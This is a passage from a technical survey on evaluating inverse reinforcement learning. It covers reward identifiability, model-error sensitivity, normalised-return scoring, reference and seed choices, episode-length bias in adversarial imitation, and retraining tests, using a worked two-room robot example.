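For example, suppose the robot pursues A, and an observer watches it act once with a discount factor of 0.9 and once with 0.5. Any reward that fits the first record is A plus c(s) − 0.9c(s′) for some function c, and any that fits the second is A plus d(s) − 0.5d(s′) for some d. For a reward to fit both, these two expressions must be equal on all four steps. The steps that stay put give 0.1c = 0.5d in each room, so c = 5d. Substituting this into the step from L to R gives 5d(L) − 4.5d(R) = d(L) − 0.5d(R), which holds only if d(L) = d(R). The only rewards that fit both records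 are therefore A plus a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a test that needs only the transitions and discount factors. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, so n states give 2n unknowns. Each pair of state and action gives one equation, because the reward worked out from the first environment must equal the reward worked out from the second. The rank of the system, which is the number of equations that don't follow from the others, must be 2n − 1. This is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal a constant added to every reward. The condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to that constant. For the robot, the required rank is 3, and the two discount factors achieve it. Two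 demonstrators met the condition in all 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. They also met it on a grid of 100 squares, whether they differed in how often their moves went astray or only in their discount factor.

Meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee that the reward is easy to estimate. The robot still meets it with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89. But at 0.89, reward B predicts the right room 75.0% of the time and reward A 73.1%, and an observer would need about 2,000 steps before the gap reached two standard errors. If the second discount factor were 0.5 instead, twenty steps would usually be enough. When the transitions are estimated, a small error in them can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a margin by which the estimated system has to pass.

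Some environments fail the test no matter how many demonstrators there are. Nobody can recover the full reward if part of the state, like the weather, changes entirely by itself. A farmer who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it will plough the same fields on the same days if neither can affect the weather.

A reward can transfer to a new environment even when it isn't unique. It does so exactly when observing a demonstrator there would add no new constraint on the reward. In a grid with random wind, a reward that fitted demonstrators under four wind patterns also gave the optimal policy under an unseen pattern. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm deciding how much to invest under random shocks to its productivity. Demonstrations at two levels of volatility left the reward far from unique, with a rank of 552 when 799 was needed for uniqueness. The recovered reward still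 predicted the firm's behaviour at a third level, fifteen times the higher of the two.

The second demonstrator is hard to find in practice. Nobody can set a person's discount factor, so Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent through an environment that changes over time. This works only if r(s, a) stays the same. Under reward A, if a door sticks a fifth of the time, the expected reward for moving falls from 1 to 0.8, so r(s, a) differs between the two environments and the theorem does not apply.

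An evaluator with more control can design the environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner who may impose any transitions on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. Bisection illustrates why so few suffice. The learner offers an optimal agent a choice between a middling state for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The agent's choice shows whether the middling state is worth more or less than the gamble. Each change of the odds can halve the remaining uncertainty, so ten rounds can narrow it about a thousandfold. If the learner can only pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. Cao and colleagues summarise this work,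 together with a 2017 sequel by Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh on repeated tasks, as recovering a state-only reward up to a shift and a scale. The scale remains undetermined because these demonstrators make no errors.

A deadline can also substitute for a second environment. In 2021 Kuno Kim and colleagues studied tasks of fixed length with deterministic transitions, where the reward stays the same at every step but the demonstrator's behaviour changes as the end approaches. If the robot has two steps left, the observer can infer the difference between the two actions' rewards in each room from its choices on the last step, because there is no future to consider. It would go to the right room 73% of the time under A and 99.995% of the time under B. One step earlier, the robot's choice in L also depends on how much a last step in R is worth compared with a last step in L, so the observer can infer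 how rewards in the two rooms compare. The two differences within rooms and this comparison between them determine the four entries up to a constant. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The observer has to know what the demonstrator receives at the end, and needs many short runs, whereas one long record would be enough for an endless task.

### Restricting the form of the reward

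A state-only reward gives every action in a state the same immediate payoff, so one action can be better than another only because of where it leads. If the robot chooses the right room (R) 73% of the time, R must be worth 1.11 more than the left room (L). Up to a constant, the only state-only reward that produces this difference is 1.11 for every step that begins in R.

With deterministic transitions, such a reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. L and R are linked because the robot can reach both from L. In a task that alternates between mornings and evenings, no morning is linked to an evening, so one could add 0.9 to each morning's reward and subtract 1 from each evening's without changing the agent's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine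 proposed a similar condition for their adversarial method, but Cao and colleagues found it imprecise and, on some readings, too weak.

Behaviour can contradict the state-only assumption. A robot pursuing C chooses R 65% of the time from L and 99.6% of the time from R. No state-only reward produces two different percentages here, because the robot has the same two destinations from either room. An observer would therefore know that the reward depends on the actions themselves, in this case through the fine for leaving. Fuel, effort and tolls could have the same effect.

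Evaluators can also restrict the reward by assuming it depends only on certain features. In the simulated firm, Rolland and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment. Two environments were then enough to determine the three weights exactly. Even the additive constant was fixed, because no weighted sum of these features equals a nonzero constant everywhere. But the evaluator has to know the right features. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model is missing states, the effects of beliefs and constraints can end up in the reward. If a bridge closes at night and the model doesn't record the time, drivers will appear to dislike the bridge.

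Preferring sparse rewards, those with few non-zero entries, is guaranteed to find the true reward only when that reward is very sparse. No reward with fewer than two non-zero entries explains the robot's 73%, but six rewards with exactly two do, including both A and B. Minimising the sum of absolute values, a common substitute for counting entries, gives a reward of 0.53 for staying in R and −0.53 for staying in L, which is neither A nor B. A true reward with k non-zero entries is sure to be the sparsest candidate if every possible shaping term changes more than 2k entries. For the robot, some shaping terms change only three entries, so the guarantee covers only rewards with a single non-zero entry.

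Assuming low rank works less well in this example. If the reward is a table with a row for each room and a column for each action, rank one means that one row is a multiple of the other. B, the state-only reward of 1.11 and infinitely many other candidates have this property, but A doesn't. An evaluator who assumed rank one would therefore discard the true reward and still have no unique answer. The assumption gives a unique reward only when no two tables of the assumed rank differ by shaping.

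### Keeping the whole feasible set

A method can also return every reward that fits the demonstrations, known as the feasible set, rather than choose one. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues developed this approach in 2021 for optimal demonstrators and analyzed how errors in the estimated transitions and policy affect the set. In 2024 Filippo Lazzati and colleagues adapted it to fixed datasets in which some actions are never tried. They bound the feasible set between two others. The smaller contains the rewards that fit no matter what the untried actions would have done, and the larger contains those that fit for at least one possibility. Suppose a robot has never tried to leave R, so nobody knows what "move" does there. A reward of 1 per step in R and 0 in L belongs to both sets. A reward of 1 in R and 5 in L belongs only to the larger set, because it fits only if moving wouldn't get the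 robot to L. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who aren't optimal.

Two feasible sets are usually compared by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other. Suppose the evaluator knows that the robot gets a bonus p for entering R, pays a fine q for leaving it and gets nothing else, with both numbers between 0 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in R is optimal if q ≥ 0.9p. An evaluator who wrongly took the discount factor to be 0.8 would get q ≥ 0.8p. The worst case is p = 10 and q = 8, which belongs only to the second set. If the gap between two rewards is the largest difference in any entry, the nearest member of the first set has p about 9.5 and q about 8.5, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.53.

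The bounds on p and q are necessary because a reward that fits still fits when scaled up, so the distance between the two sets would otherwise be infinite. The distance is also in raw reward units. With γ = 0.9, if two rewards differ by at most 0.53 at every step, a policy that is optimal for one can lose up to 2 × 0.53/(1 − 0.9), or about 10.5, under the other. So a distance between sets is reassuring only if it is small compared with 1 − γ.

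Anyone who needs a single reward still has to choose one from the set. Skalse and Abate point out that no rule for choosing can avoid error. If two rewards in the set are a distance δ apart, the chosen one is at least δ/2 from one of them, and that one could be the true reward. Keeping the whole set lets an evaluator report a range instead. In the example with p and q, the robot loses between 0 and 10 by leaving R for one step.

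### Separating preferences from irrationality

The uniqueness results above all assume a known link between reward and behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

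Without further assumptions, the observed policy cannot narrow the set of rewards, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces that policy. An assistant trying to serve the person could also do badly, because whatever policy it followed, some reward compatible with the evidence would make its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" makes that program produce the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But some absurd explanations are almost that short. In one, the person wants nothing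 and follows the policy blindly. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each state, and greedily takes that reward without looking ahead. In a third, the person gets −1 for whatever the policy does, and picks the worst action every time.

A realistic account of human goals and biases has to describe more than the behaviour alone, so it is likely to be longer. Even if the observer found it, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back would give an account of nearly the same length with the opposite preferences. Observing behaviour in more environments resolves the ambiguity due to shaping, but not this one, because a robot that always does its best to minimise −A behaves, in every environment, exactly like one that does its best to maximise A.

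Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the correct explanation could be a single symbol. They rely on "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely, and call their central propositions semi-formal. Still, the operations they need, such as flipping a sign or taking a maximum, are short in any language people actually use. So some assumption about what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think people already share such assumptions, since people often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from data in a separate step, and had considerable practical difficulties.

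### How much an imperfect model matters

Most evaluators have a rough model of the demonstrator and need to know how much the model's errors matter. A good fit to the demonstrations doesn't rule out these errors, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the demonstrator model are harmless. A wrong σ is harmless because it changes only the reward's scale, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. By this standard, no other error in the soft-optimal model is harmless. Suppose the robot pursues A but is careless in L and careful in R, and so chooses R 65% of the time from L and 99.6% of the time from R. The evaluator will infer C, including a fine that doesn't exist. More kinds of error are harmless in the original Bayesian model, whose demonstrator makes errors but doesn't plan for them, if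 the evaluator only wants an optimal policy. The real demonstrator then only has to give every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest. If the model assumes perfect optimality, no error is harmless.

Small errors in the discount factor can matter more. Suppose the robot pursues A with a discount factor of 0.9 and the evaluator assumes 0.89. One reward that fits gives 891 for moving from L to R, −109 for staying in R, −1,000 for leaving R and 0 for staying in L. This is A plus shaping, with Φ(R) = 1,000 and the wrong discount factor, so at 0.89 it reproduces the 73% exactly. At 0.9, a robot pursuing this reward goes to L more than 99.9% of the time, because staying in R forever gives a discounted total of −1,090, while leaving and staying in L gives −1,000.

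Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can have such an effect under all the standard models. They measure the effect with STARC, a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 (explained in a later section), and find that no error is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. For example, a reward of 1,000 for finding a door stuck and −250 for getting through averages zero if the door sticks 20% of the time, but if it really sticks 21% of the time, the average is 12.5, far more than anything in A.

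A second demonstrator doesn't necessarily expose the mistake. Suppose the true reward is B and an observer watches the robot at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but believes the second is 0.8. One reward, unique up to a constant, still fits both records perfectly. It gives 37 for entering R, −3 for staying there and −40 for leaving. For a robot with a discount factor of 0.99, it predicts the right room 7% of the time, but the correct figure is 52%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a small test environment. With two demonstrators, every pair of assumed discount factors had a unique reward that reproduced their behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

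Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the recovered reward. A robot pursuing 0.01·A chooses the right room 50.25% of the time, and one pursuing −0.01·A chooses it 49.75% of the time. A little sampling noise could make one policy look like the other, yet the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum.

One objection is that these cases are very unusual. Skalse and Abate accept this for noise in the policy, where the proof depends on rewards close to zero, which a minimum size would exclude. For the discount factor and the transitions, they answer that every true reward has a very different counterpart that the data can't distinguish from it. But a sensible method might not return that counterpart. In the example with 0.89, the counterpart's entries are hundreds of times larger than A's, and an evaluator who knew that rewards average 0.5 in each room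 would recover A exactly despite the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate expect most of their results to hold when the set of rewards is restricted, but knowledge this specific clearly helps.

Others are more optimistic about imperfect models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) found conditions under which the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions require a single best-fitting reward, which the demonstrations rarely provide, and that Hong and colleagues measure error by the raw distance between rewards. Viano and colleagues (2021) designed an algorithm to withstand errors in the transitions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) provide the most encouraging evidence, from experiments with a range of simulated human biases. A wrong model of the demonstrator could lead to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as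 the model improved.

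## Scoring the policy by normalised task return

Narrowing the candidates to a single reward takes assumptions that evaluators can rarely check. In benchmarks, most of them avoid the problem. They take the policy that a method yields, measure how much of the true reward it collects, and never compare the recovered reward's numbers with anything. The usual measure is the normalised return:

(J(policy) − J(random)) / (J(expert) − J(random))

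Here J is the expected return under the true reward. "Random" is a policy that picks every action with equal probability, and "expert" is the demonstrator or, in some papers, an optimal policy. A score of 0 means the policy does only as well as the random policy, and 1 means it does as well as the expert.

Suppose the true reward is A and the robot starts in L. A random robot ends half its steps in R, so its return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An optimal robot's return is 10. A policy that is optimal for A, B or C moves to R and stays there, so it scores (10 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 1. B's bonus of 10 and C's fine of 5 don't change the score, because the recovered reward affects it only through the policy. The all-zero reward has no definite score, because it makes every policy optimal. Training on it could produce a robot that goes to R and stays there (score 1), one that moves at every step (0.05) or one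 that never leaves L (−1).

*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that subtracting the random return makes zero mean chance on every task, and dividing by the gap between the expert and random returns makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. Raw returns can be hard to interpret. In *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026), for example, the expert's return is 36 on one task and −28 on another, where a random policy gets −79.

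Harmless changes to the true reward also leave the normalised scores unchanged. If the true reward were B and the robot started in R, every policy's return would be 10 lower than under A. The random policy would get −5 and the optimal policy 0, but all the scores would stay the same. A plain percentage of the optimal return lacks this property, and under B it would require dividing by zero. Even adding 1 to every reward in A would raise the random policy's percentage from 50 to 75. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a fraction of the optimal return, but it includes a random policy among its baselines, so readers can see what score chance would give.

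Evaluators have to score a policy by the true reward, because a policy can do well by the reward it trained on and still fail at the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model judge whether a simulated robot arm had completed an assembly task. The reward from these judgements rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. These rewards didn't come from inverse reinforcement learning, but an agent trained on a recovered reward can fail in the same way.

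### Expected value difference and inverse learning error

Researchers have trained policies on recovered rewards and observed their behaviour since the field began. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and trace it to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. Two papers from 2011 turned it into a measure of lost value.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim give an example of how raw distances between reward functions mislead. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a prize with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a reward of −100. It can listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. Cutting the prize's reward to 5.68 changes the reward function by a distance of 6.10 but leaves the best policy the same, with a value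 of 1.93 under the true reward. Raising the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a slightly smaller change, with a distance of 5.73, but it leads to a different best policy, whose value under the true reward is only 1.02.

Choi and Kim therefore compared the value of the expert's policy with that of the best policy for the recovered reward, measuring both under the true reward from the agent's starting point. Arora and Doshi credit them with the inverse learning error, which the survey writes as

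‖V(expert) − V(learned)‖ₚ

Each V lists the value of every state under one of the policies, measured with the true reward. The p-norm combines the differences into one number, for instance by taking the largest. The error can be zero even when the two policies differ, if both are optimal.

In the other paper, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used the name "expected value difference". In its common form, this is

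J(best policy for the true reward) − J(best policy for the recovered reward)

with both returns again measured under the true reward. It is the regret of the second policy, meaning the return lost by not following the best one. Levine and colleagues tested their method on grids of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects, repeating each test in eight random environments. With 16 or more demonstrations, the recovered rewards led to policies about as good as those from the true reward.

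If the upper reference is an optimal policy, the normalised return is 1 minus the expected value difference divided by the gap between the optimal and random returns. For example, if an optimal policy earns 10 and a random one earns 5, a robot that earns 9 has a difference of 1 and a score of 0.8. Calculating the difference doesn't require a random policy, but the result is in units of the true reward, so multiplying that reward by 100 also multiplies the difference by 100. In one of Choi and Kim's tests, a rover that collects rock samples lost 13.42, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the expert earned 21.11.

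The inverse learning error covers states where the agent never starts. A robot that always stays where it is loses nothing if it starts in R and loses 10 if it starts in L. If every test began in R, this robot would get a perfect score on both the normalised return and the expected value difference, but its inverse learning error would be 10 because that measure takes the largest gap. Arora and Doshi point out that counting how often two policies choose the same action is no substitute, because one wrong choice can ruin the task. The always-stay robot chooses correctly in half of the rooms, yet it does worse than chance when it starts in L.

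All these measures evaluate policies, so a good score doesn't show that the recovered reward is close to the true one. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, adapted the expected value difference to a Bayesian method by drawing rewards from the inferred distribution and scoring each one's best policy. In four simulated settings for treating sepsis, their method had lower differences than an earlier method when demonstrations were scarce. They concluded that the distribution was more concentrated around the true reward, but that doesn't follow, because a distribution spread evenly over A, B and C would have a difference of zero.

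### Which policy to score

With an adversarial method, an evaluator can score the policy trained alongside the reward or train a new one on the finished reward. The jointly trained policy's return mainly shows how well the method imitates. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward as program code and compares this method with generative adversarial imitation learning on four simulated robots. The imitation method yields no usable reward, but its policy had the highest return of all on the humanoid, 6,521, compared with 6,455 for a policy trained on the true reward.

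For language models, Beigi and colleagues trained a new policy because two rewards can agree on average and still differ where training is most sensitive. They counted wins and also measured how much less of the original reward the new model earned than the tuned one. This measure is an expected value difference with the demonstrator in place of the optimal policy.

Training a fresh policy can be hard. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains one for a maze and reports its success rate, and trains another for a simulated kitchen and counts the chores completed. On two tasks with more dimensions, it checks only whether the recovered reward separates good recordings from bad ones. For the robot, this check would reveal C's mistake only if some recordings showed the robot leaving R.

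The evaluator also has to decide whether the scored policy may act randomly. Levine and colleagues scored the best deterministic policy, even though they modelled the demonstrator as soft-optimal. They argued that scoring soft-optimal policies would be unfair to maximum-margin methods, which do not assume that model. The robot example provides another reason to score a deterministic policy. The table shows normalised returns from L when the true reward is A, the upper reference is an optimal policy and σ = 1.

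| Recovered reward | Optimal policy | Soft-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Zero everywhere | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |

With soft-optimal policies, C scores almost twice as high as the true reward. Its imaginary fine makes the robot more likely to stay in R, so it collects more of A. Doubling A would also raise the score, from 0.46 to 0.76, even though the doubled reward is equivalent to A.

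One advantage of soft-optimal policies is that each reward has only one. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), which studies games with very many interchangeable players, relies on this uniqueness to justify judging a reward by its policy. Without it, several policies can tie as optimal, even when the reward is not zero everywhere, and the score then depends on which one is chosen. In Choi and Kim's rover test, the recovered reward gave the expert's policy and the newly computed one the same value, but under the true reward the new policy fell 13.42 short of the expert's 21.11.

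How a trained policy picks its actions affects scores in ordinary reinforcement learning too. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) tested agents on unseen levels of simple video games. On CoinRun, a platform game, the agents scored 0.14 when they sampled actions from their policy's probabilities and −0.29 when they always took the most likely action. On FruitBot, always taking the most likely action did better, scoring 0.81 against 0.72 for sampling.

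A low score can also occur when the recovered reward is right but the training algorithm fails to optimise it, which Gleave and colleagues describe as a false negative. Evaluators can check for this by training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice. If that policy also does badly, the low score is weak evidence against the recovered reward.

### Choosing the random and expert references

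Because *GRACE* reports raw returns, readers can check how much a score depends on the upper reference. Its own upper reference is a policy trained on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the returns of a random policy on the same four robots, and returns that earlier work treats as optimal. The table scores the policies trained on one set of *GRACE*'s recovered rewards against both upper references. The comparison is rough because the two papers may use different versions of the simulated robots.

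| Robot | Return in *GRACE* | PPO on the true reward | Score | Listed "optimal" return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,106 | 2,212 | 0.95 | 3,226 | 0.65 |
| Walker | 2,229 | 2,675 | 0.83 | 3,946 | 0.56 |
| Ant | 6,085 | 6,239 | 0.98 | 3,942 | 1.53 |
| Humanoid | 5,921 | 6,455 | 0.92 | 5,165 | 1.15 |

The recovered reward for the hopper looks nearly perfect against one reference and mediocre against the other. The PPO reference is better for judging the reward, because it had the same kind of training. The listed returns are better for comparing results across papers, but a score of 1.53 shows that a policy can exceed a return listed as "optimal".

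Scores above 1 also occur when the demonstrator is weak. If the two-room robot's demonstrator is soft-optimal with σ = 1, its return is only 7.31, so an optimal policy scores (10 − 5)/(7.31 − 5) = 2.16. Even a soft-optimal policy for the wrong reward C scores 1.92. Such scores mean the policy collects more true reward than the demonstrator did. This may be welcome, but the recovered reward need not be the cause.

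*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that its imitation method, ILDE, performed 5.33 times as well as the expert on average over six Atari games. ILDE combines several reward terms, including exploration bonuses and the imitation reward from an older method, VAIL. On its own, VAIL reached only 0.37 of the expert's performance. Removing the VAIL reward from ILDE lowered its average only to 4.71, so most of the high score came from the other terms.

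When the demonstrator is weak, an evaluator can set the top of the scale at an upper bound on the task's return. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) calculates this bound by multiplying the largest possible reward per step by the length of an episode, which gives 1,000 for a simulated running cheetah. It then scores the expert at 0 and the bound at 1. The bound may be unreachable, in which case even the best possible policy would score below 1.

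The "expert" score in a table can be a success threshold rather than an expert's return. For its simulated humanoids, *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the return at which the benchmark counts the task as a success. The random reference also affects the normalised score. On the crawling task, a random policy gets 273 of the 700 needed, so a return of 300 is 43% of the target but has a normalised score of only 0.06.

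An error in either reference changes the score more when the two references are close together. The study of video games used published constants whose lower reference came from agents trained without seeing the game. For CoinRun, the constants are 5 and 10. A random policy had a normalised score of −0.41 on the training levels, which means its return was about 2 points below the lower reference. In StarPilot, where the references are 61.5 apart, a 2-point error would change the score by only 0.03.

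The same happens if the robot's demonstrator is close to random. With σ = 10, the demonstrator goes to R 52.5% of the time and gets an average return of 5.25, so an optimal policy scores 20. If the evaluator mismeasures the random return as 5.1 instead of 5, the score rises to 33. An evaluator should therefore publish the two reference returns along with the score.

Some papers clip extreme scores. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation*, for example, sets scores below chance to 0 and scores above the expert's to the maximum. This would give the robot that never leaves L the same score as a random one, hiding that it reliably does the wrong thing. Clipping would also hide a badly chosen reference.

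### Seeds and averages

Training a policy involves chance, so evaluators repeat it with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The number of seeds varies widely. *RIZE* (2025), another imitation method, used five, and ILDE's tests used ten. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which recovers rewards from one or ten recorded trajectories, reports using 42 and measures each policy over ten episodes. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* used 100 on three of its tasks and 50 on the fourth.

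Five seeds are often too few to distinguish two results. On the walker, *GRACE* reports 2,072 ± 576 with one language model writing the reward and 2,229 ± 600 with another. If the ± values are standard deviations, a difference of this size would reach two standard errors only with more than 100 seeds per model.

If the evaluator recovers one reward and trains 100 policies on it with different seeds, the spread in scores measures only how reliable the training is. To find out whether the method would recover a similar reward from another batch of demonstrations, the evaluator has to repeat the whole process, starting with new demonstrations.

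Evaluators usually then average the scores over tasks, but a plain mean can hide large differences on individual tasks. In the table of *GRACE*'s results, the mean score is 0.92 with the first reference and 0.97 with the second, although the score for the ant differs by more than half a point. One extreme task can also dominate the mean. A method that only matched the expert on five games, scoring 1 on each, but scored 27 on a sixth would average 5.33.

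*ANO* (2026) reports the mean, the median and the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to one lucky game, but it can hide a failure. If a method scores 1 on seven tasks and −1 on the eighth, the plain mean is 0.75 and the interquartile mean is 1. To someone checking whether a recovered reward is safe to use, the eighth task may be the most important result, so individual task scores should appear next to any average.

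### When the length of an episode gives away the task

If the agent can end an episode early, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy. Suppose L has an exit that ends the episode with a reward of 0. Under A, the robot ignores the exit because going to R and staying there gives a return of 10. If we subtract 2 from every reward, staying in R gives −1 per step, or −10 in total, while taking the exit gives −2 once. The robot then leaves immediately, and its return under A is 0.

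A recovered reward can therefore score well or badly because of its sign alone. Generative adversarial imitation learning is especially prone to this. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. One common training reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. If the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5, the agent receives +0.69 per step under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early.

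Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks in *DERAIL* to expose this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. They ran three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, averaging over 15 seeds. Two matched the expert when the rewards were +1 but did worse than a random policy when they were −1. The third succeeded when the rewards were −1 and failed when they were +1. An evaluator who ran only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about all three.

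Popular benchmarks have the same weakness. In the standard version of the simulated humanoid, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends if the robot falls, and the true reward includes 5 for every step it stays up. A robot that stood still throughout would get a return of about 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort, which is a normalised score above 0.9 given the listed reference returns of 120 and 5,165. Any positive constant reward would be enough to encourage the robot to stay up, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that the recovered reward has anything to do with walking.

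The bias can also make a good method look bad. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that when an episode can end in several ways, heavy penalties may lead the agent to end it as quickly as possible without finishing the task. The constant therefore matters in such tasks, and a method that recovers a reward "up to a constant" leaves it undetermined.

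*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that some of these biases in effect build knowledge of the true reward into the method. It treats the end of an episode as a state in which the agent remains forever, and it learns a reward for that state too, so that the agent can compare stopping with continuing. Another proposal is to use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which can be positive or negative and is zero when D is 0.5. The 2021 study's argument for this reward assumes that the discriminator always recognises the demonstrator's actions. Early in training, the discriminator may classify nearly all of the agent's own steps as fakes, which makes every reward negative and gives the agent an incentive to end the episode.

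Evaluators can check for the problem by training one policy on a reward of +1 everywhere and another on −1 everywhere. If either scores about as well as the policy trained on the recovered reward, the task score isn't evidence that the method has learned more than a constant reward. Evaluators can also fix the episode length so that the agent can't end an episode early.

### Tuning on the true reward

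Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or how many steps ahead the agent plans, and these choices can matter a good deal. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that planning over a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results faster. An evaluator therefore cannot find the best horizon simply by looking up the demonstrator's.

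If researchers try several settings and keep the one whose policy has the highest true return, they are using the reward the method is supposed to infer. Suppose a worthless method always returns the all-zero reward, and training settles on one of the robot's four deterministic policies at random. One scores 1, one scores 0.05, and the two that stay in L score −1, so the average is −0.24. But if the researchers try ten settings and report the best, they have a 94% chance of reporting a perfect score.

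Selecting among runs has a similar effect. *RIZE* plots only the top 25% of episode returns across its five seeds, to show whether its policies converge to the expert's level. A plot like this can show that a method sometimes succeeds, but the worthless method would also look good on it, because about a quarter of its runs are perfect.

Choosing the best point in training is also a form of tuning, since the true return often rises and falls during training. Some papers avoid this by deciding in advance which part of training to score. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* averages the last 200 policy updates, and *ANO* averages the last 2% of training steps. Researchers can likewise fix a method's other settings on one group of tasks and report scores only on another, or choose the settings with a measure that doesn't need the true reward, which a later section covers. It is hard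 to tell how much tuning inflates published scores unless papers report how many settings were tried and how the final ones were chosen. Without that information, a score is best read as what the method can achieve with help from the true reward, which is unavailable when the method is used on a real demonstrator.

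## Retraining on the reward and changing the environment

A policy can score 1 even if the recovered reward is wrong nearly everywhere, because the score depends only on where that policy goes. Gleave and colleagues call this a false positive. In their example, an agent can reach three states, X, Y and Z. Its user likes X best, then Y, then Z. The learned reward ranks X first but puts Z above Y. The agent goes to X, so checking its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If X later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to Z, the state the user likes least.

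Evaluators look for such errors with two tests. In a retraining test, they freeze the recovered reward, train a fresh policy on it and score that policy under the true reward. In a transfer test, they do the same in an environment other than the one where the demonstrations were made. Retraining alone would miss the error about Y and Z, since a fresh policy would go to X too. A transfer test would catch it only if the change put X out of reach.

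### Retraining in the same environment

Retraining is most informative for adversarial methods, which train a policy alongside the reward. The policy learns from successive versions of the reward, but only the last version becomes the recovered reward. By the end of training, the policy stays close to the demonstrator's route, so the discriminator gets few training examples from anywhere else, and the reward can become inaccurate there.

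Suppose the policy trained alongside the reward has settled on moving from L to R and staying there. The final reward gives 1 for both of these steps, as A does, but it also gives 5 for staying in L. The settled policy never stays in L, so it scores 1. A robot trained from scratch on this reward, starting in L, learns that staying there is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, compared with 10 for going to R, so it never leaves L and scores −1.

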